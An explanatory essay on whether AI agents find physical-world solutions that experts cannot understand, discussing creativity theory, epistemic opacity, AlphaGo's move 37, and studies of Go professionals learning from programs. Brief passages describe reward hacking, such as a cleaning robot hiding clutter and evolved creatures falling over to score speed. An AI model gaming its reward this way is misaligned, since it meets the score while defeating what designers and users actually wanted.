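# Can AI Agents Discover Solutions in the Physical World That Humans Do Not Understand?

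## What counts as new, creative and understood

Artificial intelligence systems sometimes solve problems in ways that surprise the people who built them. In the best-known case, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016, and its move 37 in the second game went against what Go teachers had long taught. Engineers and scientists have since applied similar methods to physical systems, including robots, the hot plasma inside fusion reactors, radio chips and optics experiments. Some of the results work well and look strange to specialists. Whether they are discoveries, and whether anyone understands them, depends partly on what happened in each case and partly on what "new", "creative" and "understood" mean. Each word has several meanings, and people who write about AI often switch between them.

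### Learning from a score

Many of these systems use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An agent (a program that observes and acts) tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts toward actions that earn more of it. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into an action. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising results from AI research, gives the example of a home robot that has to put away a mug. The robot gains reward for getting the mug into the sink and loses reward for breaking it.

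Suppose the robot earns 10 points when the mug reaches the sink, loses 10 if the mug breaks, and loses 1 for every second it takes. It can carry the mug, which takes six seconds and never fails, or slide it along the counter, which takes two. Sliding breaks the mug one time in ten on a dry counter and three times in ten on a wet one. Carrying therefore always earns 10 − 6 = 4 points, while sliding earns an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 2 = 6 points when the counter is dry and 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 2 when it is wet. The robot starts without this information. It tries both actions many times in both conditions, keeps a running average of the points for each, and picks the better-scoring action more and more often. It ends up sliding the mug when the counter is dry and carrying it when the counter is wet, and this rule is called its policy.

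Evolutionary search can arrive at the same rule without any individual robot learning anything. The search varies candidate solutions, scores them, keeps the best and repeats. Suppose the counter is wet half the time. "Always carry" averages 4 points and "carry when dry, slide when wet" averages 3, so the search keeps "always carry" and copies it with small random changes. One copy is "slide when dry, carry when wet", which averages 5 and replaces "always carry". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (Paul and Stokes, 2023) describes how roboticists start with a population of randomly connected neural networks and breed the fitter ones together, which may take hundreds of generations. The candidates can also be things other than rules for acting, such as circuit layouts, as long as someone has a way to score them.

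If the mug robot were instead trained on recordings of people to predict what a person would do next, it would carry the mug on wet and dry counters alike and keep scoring 4, because no recording shows anyone sliding a mug. The score-driven robot found sliding because it did not have to imitate people. It also found a policy that breaks one mug in ten on a dry counter, which most mug owners would hate. Dharna and colleagues report that programs playing the strategy game Diplomacy similarly pursued the highest average result and left little margin for bad luck, whereas experienced human players keep a wide one. Not having to imitate people also leads to reward hacking, earning a high score in a way that the designers did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for reducing visible clutter may push things under the table.

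Some game-playing programs have departed from human practice. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, started with only the rules of Go and played against itself for 40 days. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver of DeepMind recalled that it first found the corner sequences that people have refined over centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. In poker, people usually size a bet to the pot, betting perhaps 25 to 100 dollars into a pot of 100. Libratus, a program that beat leading professionals in 2017, would sometimes bet around 10,000 dollars into a pot that size. Strong players had ignored such "overbets" for years because weak players make them.

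To explain why people had missed these options, the philosopher Marta Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, points to functional fixedness, the difficulty of seeing a familiar thing in an unfamiliar use. In the classic test, people get a candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks, and must fix the lit candle to a wall. Few think of tacking the box to the wall as a shelf. Go players learn through proverbs and stock sequences, which Halina suggests speed up learning but also hide good moves. A program that learns by playing tens of millions of games against itself is not taught these proverbs.

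A system that starts by imitating humans can still go beyond them if something else follows the imitation. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy network on 28.4 million positions from 160,000 games by professionals, until it predicted the expert's next move 56 percent of the time, and only then set it to play against earlier versions of itself. AlphaGo's search procedure also favoured moves that it had rarely examined, which took it beyond anything in the training games. Today's large language models are trained in a similar order, first to predict human text and then with reinforcement learning, so it matters how much of any system's training rewarded results rather than resemblance to human examples.

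### New to whom?

Psychologists usually define a creative product as one that is both new and valuable, meaning useful, effective or fit for its purpose. The value requirement excludes what Immanuel Kant called "original nonsense". Some philosophers think it excludes too much. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird argue that an elaborate torture device could be creative even if it killed its victims too fast to torture them. This dispute matters less for machine-made designs than for art, because an engineer can measure whether a circuit does its job.

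The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, adds surprise to the definition of creativity and distinguishes two senses of "new". An idea can be new to the person who has it, which she calls psychological creativity, or new in human history, which she calls historical creativity. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to knitting up a ravelled sleeve is creative in the psychological sense, even though Shakespeare made the comparison first.

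Machines produce cases like the twelve-year-old's. In 2022 researchers built M-FOS, a learning method for games that the same players repeat many times. It found "zero-determinant extortion", a strategy that lets one player hold the other to a smaller share of the gains. The researchers had not built the strategy in, but human theorists had described it about a decade earlier. Dharna and colleagues remark that with slightly different timing, the same result would have counted as a discovery rather than a rediscovery. Historical novelty therefore depends as much on the human record as on the machine, and someone has to check that record before a claim of novelty can be accepted.

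Boden also distinguishes three ways of being creative. Combining puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way that seems improbable, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Exploring finds something that an existing style of thought already allowed but nobody had noticed, which Boden compares to a driver leaving the motorway for a small road that was on the map all along. Transforming changes the rules of the style itself, allowing ideas that were unthinkable under the old rules and that seem impossible until one sees them. Schoenberg did this when he stopped requiring a composition to return to its home key, as did Lobachevsky when he dropped one of Euclid's axioms.

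A strange machine solution could count as either exploring a conceptual space or transforming one. AlphaGo never changed the rules of Go, which suggests exploring. Halina argues for transforming, and Boden's definition of a conceptual space as a disciplined way of thinking that some social group knows and values supports her, since AlphaGo changed how professionals think about the game. Both readings are fair to Boden's words. In one sense, every physical solution is exploration, because no machine can alter the laws of physics. But a solution can change engineers' picture of what a circuit or an experiment looks like, and evidence for that has to come from the engineers.

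Boden thought it was relatively easy to get a program to produce transformations. Evolutionary programs did it by randomly changing their own rules. For the art programs she had in mind, the hard part was stating clearly enough what people value, so a person picked the images to breed from. Engineers who can measure performance numerically have less need of that person, which is one reason these methods took hold in engineering.

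### Does a discovery need someone to intend it?

Theorists commonly hold that creativity requires conscious, intentional action. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) traces this view to intuitions about cases like one from the philosopher Berys Gaut, in which someone knocks over a set of paints and by pure luck leaves a beautiful and original painting on a canvas. Gaut denies that the person was creative. If the common view is right, a machine without intentions cannot be creative, however good its output.

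The psychologist Mark Runco (2025) takes this line in a review of *The Hard Problems of AI*. He accepts that AI might produce original and effective things, but thinks this shows that the two-part definition is too loose. He would add authenticity (honest self-expression) and intentionality (mindful choice). He also notes that people often find their own problems, while AI works on what someone prompts it to do. Runco compares AI to a submarine, which moves through water but does not swim, because it makes no choices and nobody could teach swimming by describing a submarine. The point about teaching is weaker than the rest of the comparison, since poker players learned to overbet from Libratus. People can evidently learn from what a machine does without using the same process themselves.

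Stokes and Paul reach a similar conclusion in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*. Their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lays out the argument that "creative" is a compliment, and people do not properly compliment what no agent meant to do. A sunset is not creative, and a snowboarder has not been creative if their tracks happen to make a fine pattern from the air. By the same reasoning, credit for a program's output goes to its programmers. Ada Lovelace made a related point in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She argued that it could do only what people knew how to order it to do, and so could originate nothing.

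Halina argues, against Lovelace, that AlphaGo does more than follow orders that a programmer wrote down. Psychologists who test animals for insight look for mental simulation, which means trying an action in the head before doing it, and for general knowledge of how things behave, such as their weight and rigidity, which an animal can apply from one problem to the next. Halina argues that AlphaGo has something like the first capacity. Before each move it builds a tree of possible continuations, plays some of them out, estimates who is winning, and uses the results to choose what to examine next. It can evaluate a move without playing it, and it can choose one that no past game rewarded.

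AlphaGo lacks the second capacity. People adapt easily to rule changes such as Tibetan Go's extra points for holding all four corners of the board, but AlphaGo cannot. Halina concludes that AlphaGo is creative by a different route from an animal's. A clever solution is weak evidence that whatever produced it understands the problem, as her example of a crow called Betty illustrates. In 2002, researchers in Oxford reported that Betty had bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch food, and they thought she might understand hooks. But Betty sometimes went on to use the wrong end of the tool, and later work found that making hooks is part of her species' natural behaviour.

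None of this answers the argument from praise, because tree search does not show that AlphaGo intends anything by its moves. Pearson and colleagues respond to that argument directly. On their account, to call something creative is to judge that it has an ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly, and that this ability comes from how it is organised and not from chance. A stated intention is good evidence of such an ability, and so is a record of repeated success. The paint-spiller fails the test because nobody expects them to produce a second masterpiece. They build on the work of the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan, who points out that a guitar tuned to an open chord harmonises when someone strums it, which is not an accident even though the guitar has no intention to harmonise.

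This explains the spilled paint better than an account that requires consciousness, and it suggests a practical step for an engineer, which is to run the search again. The paper's evidence about ordinary usage is weaker. It counts how often the phrase "creative AI" appears in books and news, and concedes that the count includes people who deny that AI is creative. In any case, the dispute is about who deserves credit. Both sides can agree that a circuit is new and works, but that doesn't settle whether anyone can explain it.

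### Surprise and mystery

In 1994 the computer scientist Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures and scored them on their average speed over ground during ten seconds. He wanted them to walk, but some of the best scorers grew tall and stiff and fell over, which gave them a high speed while they fell. Like the behavior in many stories about inscrutable machines, this result was unexpected but easy to explain.

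Other solutions do puzzle experts at first, as Move 37 did. But a first reaction depends mostly on what the experts expected and how long they had to think, and the puzzlement may not last. Libratus's overbets baffled its opponents, but Noam Brown, who led its development, can now explain why they work. A player with the second-best possible hand faces a very difficult choice when the bet is a hundred times the pot. Brown can also explain that overbets fail when a player makes them without the right balance of strong and weak hands. This meets a reasonable standard for explaining a solution, which requires saying why it works in enough detail to predict when it will fail and to use the idea elsewhere. Runco gives the practical reason for setting such a demanding standard, which is that people who know the mechanism behind a result can predict it and change it.

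People can also use an idea well without meeting that standard. Halina quotes a remark from 1969 that people play Go "without knowing how they [are] able to play so well". This is tacit understanding, the ability to use an idea without being able to put the reasons into words, and it was common long before computers. A professional who copies a program's move and wins with it may have only tacit understanding, which still has some value.

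The remaining category is solutions that experts have studied hard and still cannot explain. These are much rarer than solutions that are merely surprising, and they take more evidence to establish. The evidence should show who tried to explain the solution, with what tools and for how long. The literature may lack an explanation only because the device worked and nobody looked for one.

### Explaining the solution, explaining the policy

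In the mug example, the robot's policy can be written as a one-line rule. If the robot instead stored that rule in a neural network with a million adjustable numbers, nobody could read the policy off those numbers, and an engineer might spend months working out how the network distinguishes a wet counter from a dry one. But it would still be clear that the robot slides the mug on a dry counter because sliding is quick and seldom breaks it. People can therefore explain a solution, which means saying why it works, without being able to explain the policy, which would mean saying how the network computes its choice.

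People can also have every step of a computation and still lack the explanation they wanted. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, by the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009), quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's example of a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody would recognise temperature or turbulence in it.

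Humphreys also introduced the standard terms for this. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, the parts that matter for knowing whether to trust the result. It is essentially opaque if the person, by nature, could never know them all. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, which run through more steps than any group of people could follow. He used the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the resulting situation, in which people must judge methods that exceed their own abilities.

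Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, points out that the definition leaves unclear what the relevant elements are. If they are large chunks of the computation, a scientist can often know them, and the process is not opaque. If they are single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This version suits machine discoveries better because it focuses on reasons and allows for partial understanding. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, also treats opacity as a matter of degree. Alvarado (2021), however, argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from any shortcoming of the people involved, in which case more skill or effort would not remove it.

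A physical invention can sometimes be studied without reference to the policy that produced it. An evolutionary search for a circuit, for example, produces a circuit that contains no network to interpret. The circuit may still be baffling, even if the search can be described on a page. A robot or reactor controller keeps running its policy for as long as the machine operates, so both the policy and the behaviour it produces need explaining. An engineer who knows why a manoeuvre works still wants to know what the network will do in conditions unlike any in its training.

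### Three meanings of "physical"

People mean different things when they say that an AI system found something "in the physical world". In the most literal case, the search runs on real hardware, and every trial is a physical event. When Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator this way in 2002, the search produced a radio receiver whose behaviour depended partly on a nearby computer monitor. A simulation would have included the monitor only if someone had thought to add it. Learning on hardware can therefore make use of facts that no one wrote down and that an investigator may not think to look for afterwards.

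More often an agent learns in simulation, and engineers then run the finished policy on a machine. Our mug robot could practise for the equivalent of years in software before it touched a cup. It would then be an embodied agent, an AI system that senses and acts through a physical body or machine, but it would have made its discovery in simulation. Simulations leave some things out and get others wrong, and a policy can come to depend on these mistakes. If the simulated counter is more slippery than the real one, a policy that slides the mug may fail in the kitchen. Engineers call this difference between simulator and world the simulation-to-reality gap.

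In other cases, a program searches through designs on a computer and people build the best one, so nothing learns to act. This method, called inverse design, starts from the desired performance and looks for a structure that delivers it. Dharna and colleagues mention programs whose proposed experiments seemed impossible to scientists until someone validated them. The physical test comes at the end and checks the design and the simulator together. An engineer puzzled by such a design at least has the equations that scored it, and can change one part at a time in software to see what breaks. Explaining a circuit that evolved on a workbench, by contrast, may require knowing what else was in the room.

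## AlphaGo's move 37

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. It played move 37 in the second game, on 10 March, and people now use "move 37" to mean any machine solution that experts would not have considered. The best-known statistic about the move is easy to misread, and later analysis with stronger programs suggests the move was less exceptional than its reputation.

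### A stone on the fifth line

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid, with Black going first. Stones never move once placed, but a player can capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. According to Banks (2016), a player usually chooses from about 200 moves each turn, compared with roughly 20 to 35 in chess.

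Go players count lines from the nearest edge of the board. The edge forms part of the boundary around a player's territory, so early moves mostly go on the third and fourth lines. A stone on the third line is good for securing territory along the side. A stone on the fourth is a little less secure but has more influence, meaning that it is more useful in later fights and in claiming the centre.

A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, one line further from the edge. The opponent usually answers by pushing along underneath. The player who made the shoulder hit gets a wall of stones facing the centre, and the opponent gets the territory below it. Six stones along the third line hold about 12 points between themselves and the edge, and six along the fourth line hold about 18. Players thought this was too much territory to give up for a wall whose value nobody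 could count exactly.

AlphaGo played black, and its shoulder hit against a white stone on the fourth line put the black stone on the fifth. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, says in the interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that players learn from a very young age to make shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line.

Trading the side for the centre, as AlphaGo did with move 37, was an old idea. In emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, Robert Jasiek recalled that the Japanese professional Takemiya used to play even higher, on the sixth line, and let opponents have fourth-line territory while he built a huge centre. Jasiek thought Takemiya would approve of AlphaGo's move. Still, hardly anyone expected the trade to be good in this position.

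### How AlphaGo picked a move

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo two months before the match. The version that played Lee had larger networks and somewhat different training but worked in much the same way.

Its first part was the policy network, which DeepMind had trained to predict human moves. The network read the board as a 19 × 19 image and gave every legal move a probability. The training games came from the KGS Go Server, a website where people play Go against each other. Practical Ethics' *A Sad Victory* (2019) describes the players as strong amateurs, though some accounts call them professionals. For each position, training raised the probability of the move the human had played.

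DeepMind then made a copy of this network and improved it by reinforcement learning in games against earlier versions of itself. The copy received a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, with no reward before the game ended. The improved copy won more than 80 percent of its games against the original.

The team next built a value network, which estimated who would win from a given position. They first trained it on complete human games, but neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers then had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on a single position from each. The two errors were now almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234, which meant that what the network had learned carried over to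 new games.

During a match, AlphaGo combined these parts in a tree search. It ran a large number of simulations, each of which started from the current position and followed one line of play. At every step the search took the move with the highest total of

average value so far + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

where c is a constant and P is the move's probability according to the policy network that imitated humans. When a simulation reached a position that was new to the tree, AlphaGo evaluated it with the value network and also with a fast, rough playout to the end of the game. It averaged the two results and used them to update every move along the path. When its time was up, it played the move that the simulations had visited most.

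An example with made-up numbers shows how such a search can reach a move that humans hardly ever play. Let c be 1, and let values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. A familiar move has a P of 0.3 and an average value of 0.05, and has received nearly all the visits so far. A strange move has a P of 0.0001 and no visits, so its average counts as 0. After 10,000 simulations, the strange move's total is 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01, too low for the search to try it. After about 260,000 simulations, its total reaches 0.051, just above the familiar move's, and the search tries it. If the new position scores −0.2, the search will not try the move again for a very long time. If it scores 0.08, the search keeps returning to the move, which with enough time collects the most visits, and AlphaGo plays it.

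The improved copy of the policy network was the stronger player, but the original gave better results as the source of P. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. Human habits therefore still influenced where AlphaGo searched first, even in the match against Lee, but its evaluation of the positions it found came mostly from its own games.

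AlphaGo also had an advantage that no robot or reactor controller has. A simulated game of Go obeys exactly the same rules as a real one, so there was no simulation-to-reality gap. Move 37 worked if it helped AlphaGo win the game.

### One in 10,000

After the match, DeepMind wrote on Google's blog that move 37 "had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". In the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo*, which Coconote has transcribed, Silver explains that he heard commentators say no human would have chosen the move, looked at what AlphaGo had calculated, and found this figure there. An estimate of this kind is the P in the formula above. It predicts what people will play and doesn't measure how good the move is.

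Accounts of the 1 in 10,000 figure for move 37 often omit the words "by a human". Google DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo*, for example, gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used". Without those words, a reader could mistake the number for AlphaGo's chance of winning. It cannot be that, because AlphaGo chose moves by how well they did in its search. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, also said that AlphaGo was confident of victory from the middle of the game. The professional commentators could not tell at that stage who was ahead, according to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016).

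The network's estimate is less remarkable than it sounds. After 36 moves about 325 points were still empty, so a player choosing at random would have picked this one about once in 325 tries, some thirty times more often than the network's estimate. But no competent player would consider most of those points, and many bad moves must have had probabilities just as low. Hassabis makes a similar point in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, where he says that anybody can play an original move at random, but that it is creative only if it is also effective. The estimate is also based on people who played on KGS and might have been different for professionals of Lee's strength.

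### The reactions

Lee was out of the room smoking when Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who placed AlphaGo's stones, put the move on the board. Michael Redmond, an American professional of the highest rank who was commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently because he thought he had copied the move wrongly. He told viewers that he didn't know whether the move was good or bad. According to second-hand reports in a post in emeraldemon's thread, Gu Li and other Chinese professionals had laughed at it.

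Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost all five of his games to AlphaGo in October 2015 and had since helped DeepMind test it. In the documentary, he calls the move a big shock. He says humans would never play it because it is bad, and adds, "We don't know why." His remark suggests that players had learned the old rule without fully knowing the reasons for it, so they could not easily tell when it might fail. The longer Fan looked at the stone, the more he liked it, and he came to see it as linking all of Black's earlier stones into a kind of network.

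Lee came back and spent more than 12 minutes on his reply, instead of the usual one or two. He lost the game and told reporters that he was speechless and had never felt ahead. He later said that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities until this move convinced him that "surely, AlphaGo is creative."

The people who built AlphaGo did not understand the move much better than the spectators did. Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office, told Dharna and colleagues that his coworker Lucas Baker, a good player who was narrating the match for the staff, was taken aback and stopped talking for a moment. Baker then tried to work out aloud why AlphaGo had played it. The people in the room spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be. In Seoul, Hassabis, a far weaker player than AlphaGo, said he was pleased that it had played surprising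 and beautiful moves "according to the commentators".

DeepMind later asked professionals to review the games in detail, and in September 2016 it published commentaries by Fan Hui, Zhou Ruiyang and Gu Li, the player said to have laughed. American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries* (2016) notes that they included assessments AlphaGo made during play. These show how the program rated its options, but they don't explain why it rated them that way.

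### How good was it?

Silver argues that the move was creative because humans neither knew the idea nor expected it, and it turned out to be brilliant. It formed a pattern in the middle of the board that he says won the game. Players have since accepted the idea as part of Go knowledge. Silver explains that during training, a program that plays against itself constantly tries small variations and keeps the ones that do well. Millions of these "micro discoveries", each built on earlier ones, can add up to an idea that nobody has had before.

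Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls move 37 decisive and writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. He also thinks that true invention would take more, such as inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go.

KataGo is a free Go program, much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, that many players now use to check their games. Its analysis of game 2, which AI Sensei published as *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), supports move 37. KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played on the same point. Its main developer, also a strong amateur player, agrees that the move was good but doubts it was very special. He says a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25 percent before any search. KataGo's evaluation of the game hardly changes over move 37 and the next two or three moves,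 Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about equally good.

AlphaGo's 1 in 10,000 was its estimate of the chance that a human would play the move. KataGo's 25 percent is closer to a first guess at what a very strong program would choose, because its network learns from the program's own games. The gap shows that the move was far from human habit but looks ordinary to a program that learned from its own play.

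KataGo's flat evaluation mostly shows that move 37 was not an error. The value of a position already assumes the best available move, so with a perfect evaluation, playing that move leaves the value unchanged and a worse move lowers it. A brilliant move and a routine one would both produce a flat line. KataGo's evaluation is not perfect, but it is good enough for this reasoning to mostly hold. The stronger evidence against calling move 37 decisive is that other moves were about as good. AlphaGo would probably have kept the same chances by playing one of them, even if the stone from move 37 was in exactly the right place a hundred moves later.

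If Silver's account is fully right, AlphaGo found something that the best players in the world lacked, and won a game because of it. The KataGo developer's account is that AlphaGo found a sound alternative that human teaching had ruled out, but won because it judged positions a little better than Lee over the whole game. The second account fits the evidence better. In that account, the move was still new to nearly everyone who saw it, and the old rule was still wrong, at least as an absolute rule, but no single stroke of genius turned the game.

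It is harder to say whether anyone can explain the move. When Fan Hui spoke of a network of stones, he was describing in hindsight what the stone did. The KataGo developer thinks a real explanation may not be possible in words, because the move depends on a general sense of which positions one would rather have. He suspects that most verbal accounts would only satisfy people's curiosity. Professionals who would now consider such a move have mostly trained their instincts by practising with programs. One could test them by showing them similar-looking boards and asking on which ones the fifth-line shoulder hit is good. A professional might do well on this test and still be unable to write down the rule.

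That would be tacit understanding, which Go players were used to. As Practical Ethics points out, professionals often explain a move by saying that it felt right. The developer puts move 37 on the same scale as surprising moves by top humans, who also use intuition to find moves that strong amateurs would miss. So the move is weak evidence for solutions that humans cannot understand. Players can recognise when it works and learn to use it, though they may not be able to explain why it works.

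### Does the search make it less creative?

AlphaGo looked through huge numbers of continuations, which makes some people less impressed by it, but it searched selectively. In its match against Fan Hui, it examined thousands of times fewer positions than the chess computer Deep Blue had against Garry Kasparov in 1997, and relied on its networks to choose which ones were worth examining.

Calculation alone is also poorly suited to finding move 37, because there was no fight for the search to solve. A decent player can easily see the likely replies and the shapes they lead to. The difficulty is judging whether those shapes will be worth having 50 or 100 moves later, and the KataGo developer thinks that neither people nor programs can settle this by brute force. A display in DeepMind's control room showed AlphaGo reading 50 or 60 moves ahead, but only along a small fraction of the possible lines.

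AlphaGo's policy network, trained to imitate humans, gave the move almost no chance, so the search had to get past that low probability before the value network's evaluation of the resulting positions could affect the choice. KataGo's network, which did not start from human games, suggests the move immediately. AlphaGo therefore needed the search to overcome its training on human games, but its evaluation of the move as good came from what it had learned by playing itself. This use of search does not seem to count against AlphaGo, since people also try moves in their heads before playing them, and Halina treats AlphaGo's search as a counterpart of that ability.

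When a move works for tactical reasons, a teacher can explain it with the search tree by going through the opponent's replies and showing why each one fails. No tree of a manageable size explains move 37 this way, because every branch ends in another position that somebody has to judge.

### Lee's move 78

Lee had already lost the match when game 4 began on 13 March. Playing white, he took territory around the edges and let AlphaGo build a large area in the middle. After thinking for a long time, he wedged a stone between two black ones inside that area. Fans named this move, number 78, "God's Touch". DeepMind calculated that it also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo answered badly. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer* (2016) reported that Hassabis, writing during the game, placed its mistake at move 79. Lee won the game, his only win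 of the match.

Redmond called the wedge "really brilliant" the same day, in comments collected by beSUCCESS, but he had changed his mind by the next day. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, describes a walk around Seoul on which Redmond said he was convinced that the move did not work, although it had somehow led AlphaGo into a fatal mistake. KataGo's analysis in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) supports his view, as the program answers the wedge correctly and keeps a comfortable lead.

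Lee's move 78 was therefore less sound than move 37, but it had a greater effect on its game. It was a good move against AlphaGo, and it is also easier to explain. In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, strong players debated it by comparing particular replies and what followed from each.

AlphaGo's failure was harder to explain, and DeepMind's researchers were still going over it with Redmond at breakfast the next morning. The wedge's low probability may have kept the search from examining it before AlphaGo allowed it with move 77, but that does not explain the mistake at 79, when the stone was already on the board and every simulation started from it. A more likely cause is that AlphaGo was weak in long, sharp fights where only one exact sequence works. The KataGo developer still sees the best programs at their worst in such fights, and human professionals occasionally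 outcalculate them there. He has not seen a human beat them in the slow, whole-board judgement that produced move 37.

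## What players have learned from Go and chess programs

Professionals soon had stronger programs to learn from than the one that beat Lee. In 2017 a later version, AlphaGo Master, beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0. The self-taught AlphaGo Zero then beat Master 89–11. Gobet and Sala (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, quote Ke as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating at 5,185 and notes that no human has passed 3,900. Elo ratings predict results from the gap between two players, and with a gap this large the human would be expected to win fewer than one game in a thousand.

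Free programs of similar design appeared in 2017, so anyone with a good computer could look up a strong move in any position. These programs give a move, a win rate and a likely continuation, but not the reasons for the move, which players have had to work out for themselves.

### New patterns

In the interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Silver says that professionals now study AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences and that these have become the norm in top-level play. One of the best-known changes is the early invasion of a corner where the opponent has a stone on the 4-4 point, four lines from each of two edges. The invader plays at the 3-3 point diagonally underneath and gets a small territory in the corner, while the opponent gets a wall facing the centre. Strong programs often make this trade within the first few moves, and professionals now do too, although teachers used to say it was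 a bad one early in the game.

Move 37 gave up territory for influence, while the early invasion makes the opposite trade. A player who concluded from move 37 that walls are worth more than people thought would misplay the corner. The programs are better at choosing the trade that suits a particular board, and that skill is hard to turn into a rule.

Many amateurs have changed their openings because they heard that certain moves were now bad, and few of them can follow the reasons in detail. Some older continuations after the corner invasion have almost disappeared from amateur games, although an average player would not lose a game by choosing one.

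AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, often advanced the pawns near the edges of the board. According to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), people found this pattern by going through the program's games by hand, so they could only find patterns they already knew how to look for.

### Did professionals get better?

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, took 5.8 million moves from professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. They had KataGo choose its own move in each position, and scored the human's move as

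100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move).

If KataGo's move leads to a 54 percent chance of winning and the human's to 51 percent, the human's move scores 97. To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game, and subtracted its move number from 60. If that was move 10, the game scored 50. They looked only at the first 60 moves because earlier work had found that players' learning from AI was concentrated there.

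Move quality hardly changed from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Players also began to depart from recorded games earlier, even though the growing record makes this harder every year. The researchers compared moves before and after strong programs arrived, allowing for differences between players and between stages of the opening. Novel moves, the ones that took a game out of the record, improved by about 1.11 percentage points of win rate, and all other moves by about 0.60. On average, novel moves were 0.61 points worse than other moves before the programs arrived and only 0.09 points worse afterwards.

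*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) studied 749,190 moves by 1,241 professional Go players from 2015 to 2019. Before the free program Leela came out in 2017, the average move was 2.47 percentage points worse than the best one available. Afterwards the gap shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30.5 percent, with the largest gains early in the game and among younger players. Professionals may not consult programs during a match, so they must have learned to choose better moves on their own.

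Other things also changed after 2016, but there is some evidence that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Korean players who had no access to the new programs while in the army did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

The gains are small when measured in points. White receives a few extra points, called komi, for playing second. The blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, written by a competitive Go player, reports that raising komi by one point raises White's win rate on an empty board from 44 to 60 percent. A gain of 0.60 percentage points on each of a player's 30 opening moves adds up to 18 percentage points, so by this rough measure professionals have gained about one point of territory per game.

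### How much of it is copying?

Players may simply have memorised the programs' moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) notes that human moves have matched the programs' choices far more often since 2017, and suggests that this is because players copy the programs.

Shin and colleagues ran several tests and concluded that memorisation could not fully explain the improvement. About 40 percent of human moves matched KataGo's first choice, and when the researchers removed these, the remaining moves still showed an improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99 percent of games have left the record of earlier games by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent departed from KataGo's choice. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, treating those games as if they had been played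 before 2016. Even with this larger record, human games began to leave it earlier after 2016.

The blog post argues that these tests rest on a mistaken view of what Go players memorise. Chess players can memorise whole positions, but Go players memorise local sequences, mostly in the corners, which barely affect one another early in the game. In the post's example, a practice game left a database of 80,000 games at move 7, but by move 36 both players had still made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board. Early in the game there are also often more than ten moves of nearly equal value, so a player who plays the program's third choice from memory would count as disagreeing with it in Shin and colleagues' first test.

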